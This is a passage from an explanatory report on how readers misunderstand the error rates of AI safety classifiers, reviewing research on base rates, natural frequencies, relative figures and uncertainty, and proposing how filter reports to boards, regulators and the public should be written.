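Among undergraduates in computer science, electrical engineering and data science, 20 of 51 answered correctly. Researchers in the social sciences and digital humanities did better, with 13 of 21, and Mike and Hazzan say that most of them already knew Bayes' rule. High-school computer science teachers did worst, with 5 of 26. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the idea that practice with this particular calculation matters more than general technical skill. An engineer who can train a safety classifier may therefore still give an executive the wrong idea of how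 many of its flags are right.

### Is the wording to blame?

Some of these failures may be due more to the questions than to the people answering them, because the term "false positive rate" is ambiguous. For *When Doctors Meet Numbers*, Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein (1981) gave a multiple-choice test to 281 doctors and medical students, mostly in the Boston area, and one question asked what the term means. The table shows their answers and the figure each definition would give for the filter in the running example.

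| Meaning chosen | Medical students | Junior hospital doctors | Practising doctors | Academic doctors | The filter's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of healthy people who test positive | 69% | 16% | 15% | 29% | 0.5% |
| Share of positive results that are wrong | 0% | 60% | 26% | 49% | 98% |
| Share of everyone tested who gets a false positive | 0% | 24% | 41% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Something else | 31% | 0% | 14% | 6% | |

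Engineers use the first definition for classifiers. The second was the most popular among junior and academic doctors, and some textbooks of the time used it. Under this second definition, a false positive rate of 5% means that 95% of positive results are correct. Some of the Harvard doctors who answered 95% may therefore have reasoned correctly from a different definition.

Unfamiliar terms can't be the whole explanation, because the MPs' question defined the term and the question about lions avoided it. Berwick and colleagues also asked about a city of a million people in which 1,000 have a disease and a test is right for 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy. The question required no knowledge of jargon, but only 21% of practising doctors chose the correct range, about the same as guessing among five options. Academic doctors did much better, at 65%.

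A broader version of the objection is that percentages hide the structure of the problem. Johnson and Tubau point out that people's typical mistakes change with the format of the question, and that some people give the base rate itself as their answer, so they aren't neglecting it. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, relay an analogy from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and a colleague: a calculator built for Arabic numerals fails on Roman ones, but that doesn't mean it can't add. In Fenwick and colleagues' review, the average success rate on such problems is about 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts of people.

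So wording matters a good deal, but most people still answer incorrectly after the change. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* reports an internet security experiment in which about 14.5% of participants found the right probability, whether they saw percentages or counts. The question may have been partly at fault here too, because it asked in general terms for "the likelihood" and some people replied "not likely".

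Which side is right makes little practical difference to someone reading about a safety classifier, because companies and governments usually publish percentages, often without a base rate, and people reason poorly with such figures under either account.

### How accurate does a classifier feel?

People also form impressions of a classifier by watching it work. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers made exactly eight mistakes in 30 sentences, an accuracy of 73%, but on different kinds of sentence:

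| Where the eight mistakes fell | Accuracy people perceived |
|---|---|
| Sentences that are easy for a person | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% |
| Sentences that could describe either product | 78% |

Obvious mistakes did the most damage. A filter that removes a breast cancer awareness post, as Instagram's did, will probably seem worse than one that makes the same number of mistakes on borderline posts. Deferring to the classifier may be a more serious problem for safety. Several participants said they went along with the classifier when they were unsure. If human reviewers do that with ambiguous flags, they will confirm some false alarms, and the company will overestimate the classifier's precision.

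Whether people mind false alarms more than misses seems to depend on the task. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a study of software that finds meeting requests in emails. Users thought the software was less accurate when it was tuned to avoid false alarms than when it was tuned to avoid misses. They could delete a wrongly scheduled meeting, but a chatbot user whose harmless question is refused may not be able to correct the mistake as easily.

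### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much a stated accuracy figure affects people's trust in a model. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. They made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their guess. Some were told that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, and 80% of those in the first half of the experiment were correct.

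People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read lower figures. Halfway through, everyone found out how well the model had done on the first 20 predictions, and the stated accuracy then mattered much less. Before this feedback, stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with about 1.4% afterwards. But in a later experiment with 1,042 people, among those who saw the model get only 55% right, people who had read 90% beforehand still trusted it more than those who had read 50%.

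Even a low accuracy figure can increase people's trust in a model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot deception with a model's help. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy.

Experience doesn't reliably correct misunderstandings either. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task and warned that people seemed to rely too heavily on the accuracy they had observed over 20 predictions. A model that is right 80% of the time could easily score from 65% to 95% on a sample that small. A small trial is even less useful when the harm is rare. An executive who tried the filter in the running example on 20 conversations from ordinary traffic would have about a 90% chance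 of seeing no mistakes and about a 0.2% chance of testing it on at least one dangerous conversation.

People in the same company may also view the same classifier differently. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image detector's mistakes trusted it less than those who only watched, whether or not its accuracy changed. Reviewers who dismiss false alarms all day may therefore distrust a filter that their managers, who see only a monthly percentage, think is excellent.

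Most participants in these experiments were lay people doing low-stakes tasks, and the things they were looking for were common. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no difference, but they caution that much higher stakes might.

### Executives and AI policymakers

None of these studies tested company executives, board members or officials who regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that most local policymakers feel inadequately informed about AI. Such self-ratings can be poor evidence of what people know. In one study reviewed by Whiting and colleagues, 13 of 50 family doctors said they understood the standard measures of test accuracy, but when interviewed, only one could define any of them.

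Executives and officials can take their time and ask a statistician, which the MPs couldn't do in an online poll, but these advantages evidently don't prevent every mistake of this kind. The Home Office had a scientific adviser and a specialist contractor, and it still announced that its detector would need only 50 human reviews per million videos. The European Commission had months to prepare its report on scanning for child abuse material, and it equated 99% precision with a 0.1% false positive rate.

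### Misunderstanding or incentives?

A more cynical explanation is that many misleading figures come from people who understand them. A company benefits from a figure that makes its product look good, and it can usually choose from several truthful ones.

*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI tools that write up doctors' consultations, shows how much an error rate can depend on how errors are counted. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when the auditors changed only the standard of review. The audit also cites a vendor that advertised a capture rate of 90.2%. The vendor had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical, which a reader couldn't tell from the number. The vendor may not have meant to mislead anyone, since ignoring trivial omissions is a reasonable choice.

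The direction of the errors is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Honest confusion should sometimes make a system look worse than it is, and journalists' mistakes do go both ways. Business Insider made the Home Office's detector look far better than its announced figures suggested, while TechRadar understated the effect of Anthropic's jailbreak filter. Organisations' own figures are more often flattering. Facebook promoted a 97% detection rate that left out everything it had missed, and the government repeated the figure of 50 reviews after the Home Office had admitted it was wrong.

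But companies sometimes publish unflattering numbers. Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters triggered in up to 5% of sessions, although counting by message would have given a much smaller number. OpenAI reported that its abuse-image classifier misses far more images of Black children than of other children. Incentives also can't explain why 61% of machine-learning students got the question about lions wrong, because the students had nothing to sell. Incentives may explain why a company picks a particular number, but the number misleads only readers who don't notice what it leaves out, and the surveys suggest that most don't.

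## Which ways of presenting error rates improve understanding?

The remedy with the most evidence is to replace percentages with counts from a single group. For the running example, this means saying that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are dangerous, and that the filter flags 95 of those 100 and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies because someone who tallied a million conversations as they happened would get these numbers.

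Using whole numbers instead of percentages is not enough to make error rates clear. In "The filter catches 95 of every 100 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 5 of every 1,000 harmless ones," the two counts come from separate groups. A reader who combines the 95 and the 5 will wrongly conclude that 95 of every 100 flags are correct. The table shows the calculation a reader must do with each description to find the true share of correct flags.

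| Description of the filter | Steps to find the share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| Percentages: 0.01% of conversations are dangerous, recall is 95%, false positive rate is 0.5% | multiply 0.01% by 95%, multiply 99.99% by 0.5%, add the results, divide the first by the sum |
| Counts from separate groups: 1 in 10,000, 95 in 100, 5 in 1,000 | the same |
| Natural frequencies: 95 dangerous and 5,000 harmless conversations flagged, out of a million | add 95 and 5,000, divide 95 by the sum |
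| Natural frequencies with the total: 95 of the 5,095 flagged conversations are dangerous | at most one division |

### How much do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 Bayesian problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students solved 16% of the problems when they saw the base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate as percentages, and 46% when they saw the same information as counts, or "natural frequencies". A shorter version gave only the share of people who were both ill and positive and the share who were positive. Students solved 28% of those problems with percentages and 50% with counts. An answer was marked correct only if the student's notes showed a valid method.

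Later results were less impressive. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, an average of 4% of readers answered correctly with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Out of 100 readers, natural frequencies help about 20 and leave 76 with a wrong answer. An interim version, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 30 papers and found that natural frequencies helped less when both formats came with pictures.

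Some people given counts still get the wrong answer because they convert them back into percentages. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their working. When the problem came in counts, 49% switched to percentages, and only 9% of those who switched got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. The students chose their own method, so the gap might exist because better students kept the counts, but the group with the strongest mathematical training switched about as often as the rest. Weber and colleagues suspect that years of school statistics make percentages seem like the proper way to answer. If so, an executive who regularly reads percentages may have the same habit.

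Counts also seem to help mainly readers who are already good with numbers, who need the least help. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found this pattern in a study of 342 college students.

In the study closest to the safety classifier case, people did only slightly better with counts than with percentages. Mike and Hazzan gave 153 people on machine-learning courses their question about lion photos, which used percentages, and a matching question about diseased tomato plants, which used counts. Half answered the lion question correctly, and 58% answered the tomato question correctly. But in the tomato question, the disease affected 1 in 1,000 bushes and the classifier wrongly flagged 5 in 100 healthy ones. These counts come from separate groups, so readers still had to do all the multiplication, and this was not really a test of natural frequencies.

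All these studies required more accuracy than most decisions do. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted only answers that were right to the nearest percentage point or so. An executive who thought that 5% of the filter's flags were correct, when the true figure is 1.9%, would fail that test but still know that nearly all the flags are false alarms.

### Why do they help?

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but have argued for decades about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue from evolution that the mind should handle tallies better than percentages, because people and animals have always learned about risks one case at a time, while percentages became common only in the 19th century. They add that a tally already contains the base rate. Someone who has seen 95 flags on dangerous conversations and 5,000 on harmless ones can estimate how often a flag is right without knowing how common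 dangerous conversations are.

The rival explanation, called the nested sets account, is that counts help because they make it clear which groups are part of which, for example 95 flagged conversations among 100 dangerous ones, among a million conversations in total. On this view, any format that shows this structure should work, including percentages. Fenwick and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which students trained with the language of chances improved as much as students trained with frequencies, and 64% to 74% of them answered correctly afterwards.

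Defenders of the evolutionary account reply, fairly, that the structure of the groups was part of their argument from the start. The two sides agree on more than the length of the dispute suggests. A simpler explanation, that people dislike arithmetic, also fits most of the results. Johnson and Tubau cite evidence that performance drops sharply once a problem needs more than one operation, even when the operations are simple.

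The dispute matters when a company can't or won't give counts. In a study by Fenwick and colleagues, advanced medical students worked from diagrams with all the relevant numbers filled in. They solved 70% to 73% of the problems when the diagrams showed percentages, and 80% when they showed natural frequencies. So a good diagram can make percentages understandable, at least for readers with some background. But a fifth or more of the answers were wrong, even though the students only had to find the right number on the page.

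### An hour of training

Officials who will read many such reports could learn to turn percentages into natural frequencies themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course in which 160 gynaecologists learned to do this. The share who could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer rose from 21% before the course to 87% after it.

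The skill fades, but less than a memorised formula does. In one classroom trial that Fenwick and colleagues review, medical students had an hour's tutorial on either frequency trees or Bayes' formula. Almost none could solve the problems beforehand. Two months later, 47% of the tree group and 16% of the formula group could solve them. Motivation seems to matter too. In another experiment, the success rate among people taught the formula fell from about 60% to 20% within five weeks, but stayed near 70% among those promised a reward, some of whom had practised before the later test.

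These gains are much larger than those from a change of wording, but they require a course, which newspaper readers won't take before reading about a filter.

### Trees, icons and relabelled tables

A frequency tree divides one group into smaller ones. For the running example it looks like this:

- 1,000,000 conversations
  - 100 dangerous
    - 95 flagged
    - 5 missed
  - 999,900 harmless
    - about 5,000 flagged
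    - about 994,900 passed

The reader still has to find the two flagged groups on different branches and add them up. A "double tree" removes that step by adding a second tree, which divides the same million conversations into the 5,095 that the filter flagged and the rest. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, reviewed by Fenwick and colleagues, double trees helped learners at every level of ability, although those who were better at mathematics gained more from all the courses.

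According to the same 2017 meta-analysis, adding some kind of picture raises the success rate from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Percentages with a picture therefore work about as well as natural frequencies without one. Natural frequencies with a picture work best, though most people still get the answer wrong.

Icon arrays, which show one small symbol for each case, have helped even children. Fenwick and colleagues cite an experiment in which most fourth-graders found the exact answer with them. Making the icons more realistic doesn't seem to help, so plain squares are enough. Icon arrays are harder to use for safety classifiers because a million conversations would need a million squares, too many to print. A bar has a similar problem, since the 100 dangerous conversations would take up a tenth of a millimetre on a bar one metre long. A designer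 could draw only the flags, as 54 squares with one coloured in, but that picture would leave out the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested redesigned versions of the confusion matrix, the table engineers use to show a classifier's four possible outcomes. In a preliminary survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive".

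In the main experiment, 483 participants recruited online answered 11 questions about a program that predicts whether defendants will re-offend. People who saw the standard table got 6.65 right on average. Replacing its jargon with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" added 1.54 correct answers. Redrawing the plainly labeled table as a flow chart, with arrows from the prediction to what happened, added another 0.73. Tree diagrams and bar charts gave no significant overall improvement.

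Plain labels helped mostly on questions that required reading a number off the table. On the group of questions that included precision, such as what percentage of the people labelled high risk did not re-offend, the labels made no significant difference and the flow chart helped a little. Because re-offending is fairly common, Shen and colleagues did not test whether either design prevents the mistakes people make when a harm is rare.

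People's ratings of ease were a poor guide to which format worked best. Plain labels raised the table's rating from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart helped people answer more questions, but they rated it slightly lower than the plainly labelled table, perhaps because it was unfamiliar. A company that asks its board which format it prefers might well choose a less effective one.

*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications (2022)* later used the flow chart and bar chart together to ask people which errors they would prefer a classifier to make. It reports that showing totals, such as how many people the program labelled high risk altogether (5,095 in the running example), was very helpful when people compared two classifiers.

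### "95% fewer"

A company could say that its filter lets through 95% fewer dangerous conversations. This relative reduction is the same whether the filter stops 95 conversations in a million or 95,000 in a million. The absolute reduction is the number stopped per million.

The main evidence comparing relative and absolute reductions comes from medicine. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review, covers 35 studies. People understood the two formats about equally well, but they thought relative reductions were larger and were more willing to adopt a treatment described that way. The effect on persuasion was substantial, at about two thirds of a standard deviation. Health professionals were no more resistant than patients.

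Relative figures mislead most when the harm is rare. Most of Anthropic's synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without a filter, so the relative reduction of 95% was also a large absolute one, about 82 percentage points. In the running example the two are nowhere near each other:

| | Dangerous conversations stopped | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each kind | 95% | 0.5% |
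| Share of all conversations | 0.0095% | 0.5% |
| Number per million conversations | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Conversations screened for each one | about 10,500 | about 200 |

The first row makes the filter look obviously worthwhile, while the second makes it look pointless. Cochrane advises against giving relative figures alone because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. But an absolute percentage can be just as misleading when a harm is rare but very serious, since 0.0095% sounds negligible. The third row is the fairest, although a reader still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one dangerous conversation.

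The last row adapts a medical statistic, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. The people in Cochrane's studies understood this statistic less well than either kind of reduction, even though it looks intuitive.

### "Rare" and "highly accurate"

Describing probabilities in words avoids the arithmetic, but people disagree about what the words mean. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, once asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The United Nations climate panel tries to prevent this by defining its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many readers still took the phrase to mean a lower probability, and came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared next to it.

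"Rare" has the same problem. OpenAI described 0.15% of ChatGPT users as "extremely rare", while the radio station LBC called the same figure "staggering". Most people would also call the running example's 1 in 10,000 rare. At that rate, 1.9% of the filter's flags are right, but if 0.15% of conversations were dangerous, about 22% would be. A reader who is told only that the harm is rare can't tell which rate applies. "Highly accurate" is worse, because the reader can't even tell which measure it refers to.

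### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies and officials may leave out a margin of error for fear it will make the figure look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single estimate, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a statement that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

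| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and the writers, although a repeat of the experiment found no drop in trust in the writers. Across all five experiments, stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

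Van der Bles and colleagues regard this as reassuring, and it is for ordinary margins of error, but the range for unemployment was only about 5% either side of the estimate. In the running example, the engineers' five false alarms leave a much wider range for the false positive rate, from about 0.16% to 1.2%. In a million real conversations, that means 1,600 to 12,000 false alarms, with between one flag in 18 and one in 127 being right. The unemployment result doesn't show how readers would react to a range that wide.

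Readers may also fail to notice how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. That is a reason to explain what each end would mean for the decision, for example in reviewers' hours. Trust isn't the only goal, because readers ought to trust the company's figure less if five errors are too few to support it.

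### Letting people move the threshold

An interactive display lets an executive move the threshold and see how both kinds of error change, whereas a printed report shows only one threshold or a few. *Keeping Designers in the Loop (2019)* describes a tool of this sort that lets designers without technical training compare models with different balances of false positives and false negatives, either in a table of the four outcomes or in plain sentences. ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits for likely damage, has similarly let software developers look up the threshold that meets a target, such as a minimum precision.

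Letting people rearrange information may help them understand it. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could move the information around on cards reasoned better, whether it came as counts or as percentages, and this wasn't because they were more engaged. Moving cards is different from dragging a slider, though. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which interactive explanations of an algorithm improved non-experts' understanding but took them longer, which may be a problem for a board with ten minutes for the item.

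The figures an interactive display shows matter as much as its interactivity. Suppose an executive lowers the threshold of the filter in the running example. Recall rises from 95% to 98%, and the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 4%. Both changes look small as percentages, but per million conversations, the filter catches three more dangerous ones and wrongly flags 35,000 more harmless ones. An executive using a slider that shows only percentages could choose a bad threshold and believe the choice was well informed.

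### From patients to officials

Most of this research concerns medical tests and treatments, and many of the participants were students. No study in the Cochrane review involved policymakers or measured what participants did afterwards.

The finding about natural frequencies probably applies to officials too, because it has held for very different groups. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that doctors solved 46% of diagnostic problems when the information was given as counts, which is similar to the result for the Salzburg students. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* cites a study in which both doctors and their patients did better with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that judges and lawyers, who, like officials, decide for other people, also understand DNA evidence better in this format.

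Counts may suit officials better than patients. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) examines feedback on an online tool that predicts the success of fertility treatment, giving each result both as a percentage and as a number of couples out of 100. Of the 37 patients who responded, 24% said they did not understand what their result meant. They most often asked whether the prediction applied to someone with their particular circumstances. A regulator doesn't have that problem, because they are responsible for the whole million conversations rather than any one of them.

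The evidence on persuasion is harder to transfer from patients to officials. A patient who hears that a drug halves the risk of a fracture usually has a doctor whose job is to advise them, whereas the company that built a filter is often the one telling an official that it stops 95% of attacks. Officials can ask for the figures in another format, but only if they realise that the figures can be presented differently.

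## What should a report to a decision-maker say?

Directors at six large AI companies may soon have to judge figures like these. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and none specifies what the committee should read.

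A useful report on a safety classifier has seven items. The second column gives a question to ask if one is missing.

| The report should state | If it doesn't, ask |
|---|---|
| The decision at stake | What would you do differently if these numbers were worse? |
| What counts as harmful, and who labelled the test items | How often did two labellers disagree? |
| Expected catches, misses and false alarms, per day or per million, at a stated base rate and with a range | Out of a million real conversations, how many will it flag, and how many of those will be harmless? |
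| What happens to a flagged person or request | Does a flag lead to a refusal, a review, a ban or a call to the police, and how can someone correct a mistake? |
| The cost ratio assumed | How many false alarms did you treat as being as bad as one miss? |
| How the test differs from real use and from a determined attacker | Who tried to get past it, and for how long? |
| What would trigger a review of the threshold | Who is watching for that, and how fast could you change the filter? |

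A report should define "mistaken refusal", because the definition affects the rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, counts every harmless prompt that gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model itself refused. With one safety classifier in place, 26 of 100 harmless prompts got no answer, but the model refused 8 of the 100 without any filter. A company could therefore report 26% for this classifier, or 18% if it excluded those 8. Because the study used only 100 prompts, the 26% is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 35%.

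The review trigger has to leave the company enough time to react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a set limit, allows one month to notice and fix a problem. That figure is an arbitrary placeholder, but a company that does need a month has to start its review a month before the risk becomes unacceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) warns that a threshold that works in one setting may not work in another, so a new product should also trigger a review.

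### Rewriting "our filter is 97% accurate"

Suppose the company in the running example has told its safety committee that "our filter is 97% accurate", a figure rounded from the engineers' balanced test. The half-page below could replace that sentence. Some of its details, such as who labelled the conversations, are invented.

> We ask the committee to approve the filter at its current threshold. The filter looks for conversations in which someone seeks help to make a weapon, as our written policy defines it. Two trained reviewers labelled each test conversation, and a third settled disagreements. We think about 100 conversations in every million are dangerous, though the number could be from 50 to 500. Of those 100, we expect the filter to catch about 95 (range 93 to 96) and miss about 5. We also expect it to flag about 5,000 harmless conversations (range 1,600 to 12,000), so about one flag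 in 54 would be correct. A flagged user sees a refusal and can ask a person to check it. We do not ban or report anyone because of a flag alone. We assumed that one miss is as bad as 1,000 mistaken refusals. Any figure from 400 to 11,700 would lead to the same choice among the three thresholds we compared. Half of our test conversations were dangerous, and most were in English. We have not tested the filter against people who keep rewording a refused request, and they will probably get through more often. We will review the threshold after the first million conversations, or sooner if a tester finds a repeatable way past the filter or we connect it to a more capable model.

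The report now omits the 97% figure because the committee can't use it to decide anything. The range for false alarms is wide, but it should narrow soon after launch. Nearly every flag is a false alarm, so counting the flags in the first million conversations will give the number of false alarms to within about a tenth, before anyone has labelled anything. The miss rate will stay uncertain for much longer.

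### For a board, a regulator and the public

A board that has to choose a threshold needs to see the alternatives, and can compare them most easily one step at a time:

> Compared with the higher threshold, the present one stops ten more dangerous conversations per million and refuses about 4,000 more harmless ones. Moving to the lower threshold would stop another three dangerous conversations per million and refuse another 35,000 harmless ones. Which threshold should we use?

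Directors who would take the first step but not the second have shown, without having to name a ratio, that they consider one miss as bad as somewhere between 400 and 11,700 mistaken refusals. They may find the question easier still with daily numbers. If the company handles ten million conversations a day, the first step means stopping 100 more dangerous conversations and refusing 40,000 more harmless ones daily.

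A regulator judging adequacy needs to know what standard the filter had to meet, and whether the company set that standard before it saw the results. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this the first of five steps: developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, and against whom. For the running example, the core of such a report could be:

> Before the test, we set two limits. The filter may miss at most 8% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless ones. It missed 50 of 1,000 dangerous conversations (5%, range 3.7% to 6.5%), which meets the first limit. It wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless ones (0.5%, range 0.16% to 1.2%). We have not yet shown that it meets the second limit, because the true rate could be above 1%.

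Raw counts let the regulator check the ranges and see how more testing could settle the open question. If the company tested another 1,000 harmless conversations and found five more false alarms, the top of the range for the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.9%. The regulator should also ask how many misses there were in each language and for each type of weapon, how the company looked for them, and what outside testers found.

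Most members of the public want to know what the filter will do to them and whether it protects them:

> Our filter refuses conversations that look like attempts to make a weapon. About 100 in every million conversations are dangerous. We expect the filter to stop about 95 of those and miss about 5, and to refuse about 5,000 harmless conversations by mistake. If you have ten conversations a week, that means two or three mistaken refusals a year, and probably more if you often ask about chemistry. You can ask a person to check a refusal.

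### Which parts have been tested?

Nobody has tested the briefing as a whole. Experiments support some parts of it, such as counts from a single group and numerical ranges, but most of the participants were students, patients and members of the public.

The closest tested equivalent comes from medicine, where the GRADE system gives guideline panels a standard table for judging a diagnostic test. *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies* reports that extensive user testing shaped the current layout, but that randomised trials of its effect on understanding and decisions were still to come. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Apparent Diffusion Coefficient* contains a recent example for a scan that looks for breast cancer in the lymph nodes. The example gives results per 1,000 patients at three base rates, with a range for each count. Results for two of the three base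 rates are below. The number of false alarms is the number of healthy patients minus the number the scan correctly clears.

| Per 1,000 patients | If 15% have cancer in the nodes | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 133 (124–139) | 532 (494–557) |
| Missed | 17 (11–26) | 68 (43–106) |
| False alarms | 139 | 66 |
| Positive results that are right | 49% | 89% |

A safety team could copy this layout with very few changes, but it would have to add the cost ratio, the warning about determined attackers and the review triggers. These are inferred from past mistakes and have not been tested. The item on what happens after a flag, for instance, is there because readers of the Home Office's announcement couldn't tell whether its 50 videos in a million would be reviewed or blocked. Seven items may also be too many for some readers. A company could easily check by giving the draft to a few directors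 and asking them how many flags in 100 will be right.

### What existing formats require

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the documents now called model cards, covers classifier errors most directly. It recommends stating the threshold and the reason for it, and giving confidence intervals. It also lists four error rates, shown here for the running example:

| Error rate | Engineers' balanced test | Real traffic |
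|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: harmless items flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| False negative rate: harmful items missed | 5% | 5% |
| False discovery rate: flags that are wrong | 0.5% | 98% |
| False omission rate: unflagged items that are harmful | 4.8% | 0.0005% |

A company could publish all four from the balanced test and still leave readers believing that almost every flag is right. The card for OpenAI's abuse-image classifier avoids this by warning that precision can be very different in real use.

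System cards, which AI companies publish with new models, have no agreed contents. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in the details these cards give and proposed a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist therefore has no items for a filter's misses or false alarms, but some of its items could be useful in a report on a filter. These include which results would rule a danger in or out, what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether there were notable disagreements over how to interpret the results.

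Government guidance from 2026 mostly omits safety classifiers. In January the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft intended mainly for technical staff. Under the draft, evaluators would report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US and Britain, issued joint advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The advice explicitly excludes testing safeguards and interpreting results, both of which a reader of a filter report needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, presents a four-stage method for designing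 tests around an organisation's own goals. Those tests could cover a filter's error rates, but the framework doesn't prescribe them.

The British institute's five steps are therefore still the official guidance that best fits such a report. Developers state requirements, describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether all this is enough. The institute also sees value in publishing the result, with redactions if necessary. But the steps are about stopping misuse, and none deals with harmless requests that the safeguards refuse.

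The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, documents known limitations of safeguards, including classifiers, in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses how firms set thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient. "Threshold" there means a level of model capability that calls for more protection. A director who also reads classifier reports could easily confuse this with the score at which a classifier flags something, which is also called a threshold. No title on the Forum's publications list up to July 2026 is about reporting classifier errors.

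The format in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting a non-technical reader's needs. It is a public tool that shows the same test results in one view for researchers and another for regulators and other non-technical readers. The second view replaces technical fields with plain sentences and has three fixed headings: what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people while developing the tool and received generally positive feedback, but they have not yet run systematic usability tests. The tool covers benchmark scores for AI models, so a safety team would have to add the expected counts itself.

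### Objections to saying this much

Security staff may worry that detail helps attackers, but this depends on the detail. Someone who reads that five dangerous conversations in 100 get through learns that repeated attempts may work, which they could also discover by trying. A list of the topics or languages in which the filter misses most would be much more useful to them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and printing a statement from that party. This arrangement depends on the third party being independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that officials at the US centre, now abbreviated as CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company could use a private auditor instead, but it would be paying the auditor's fees.

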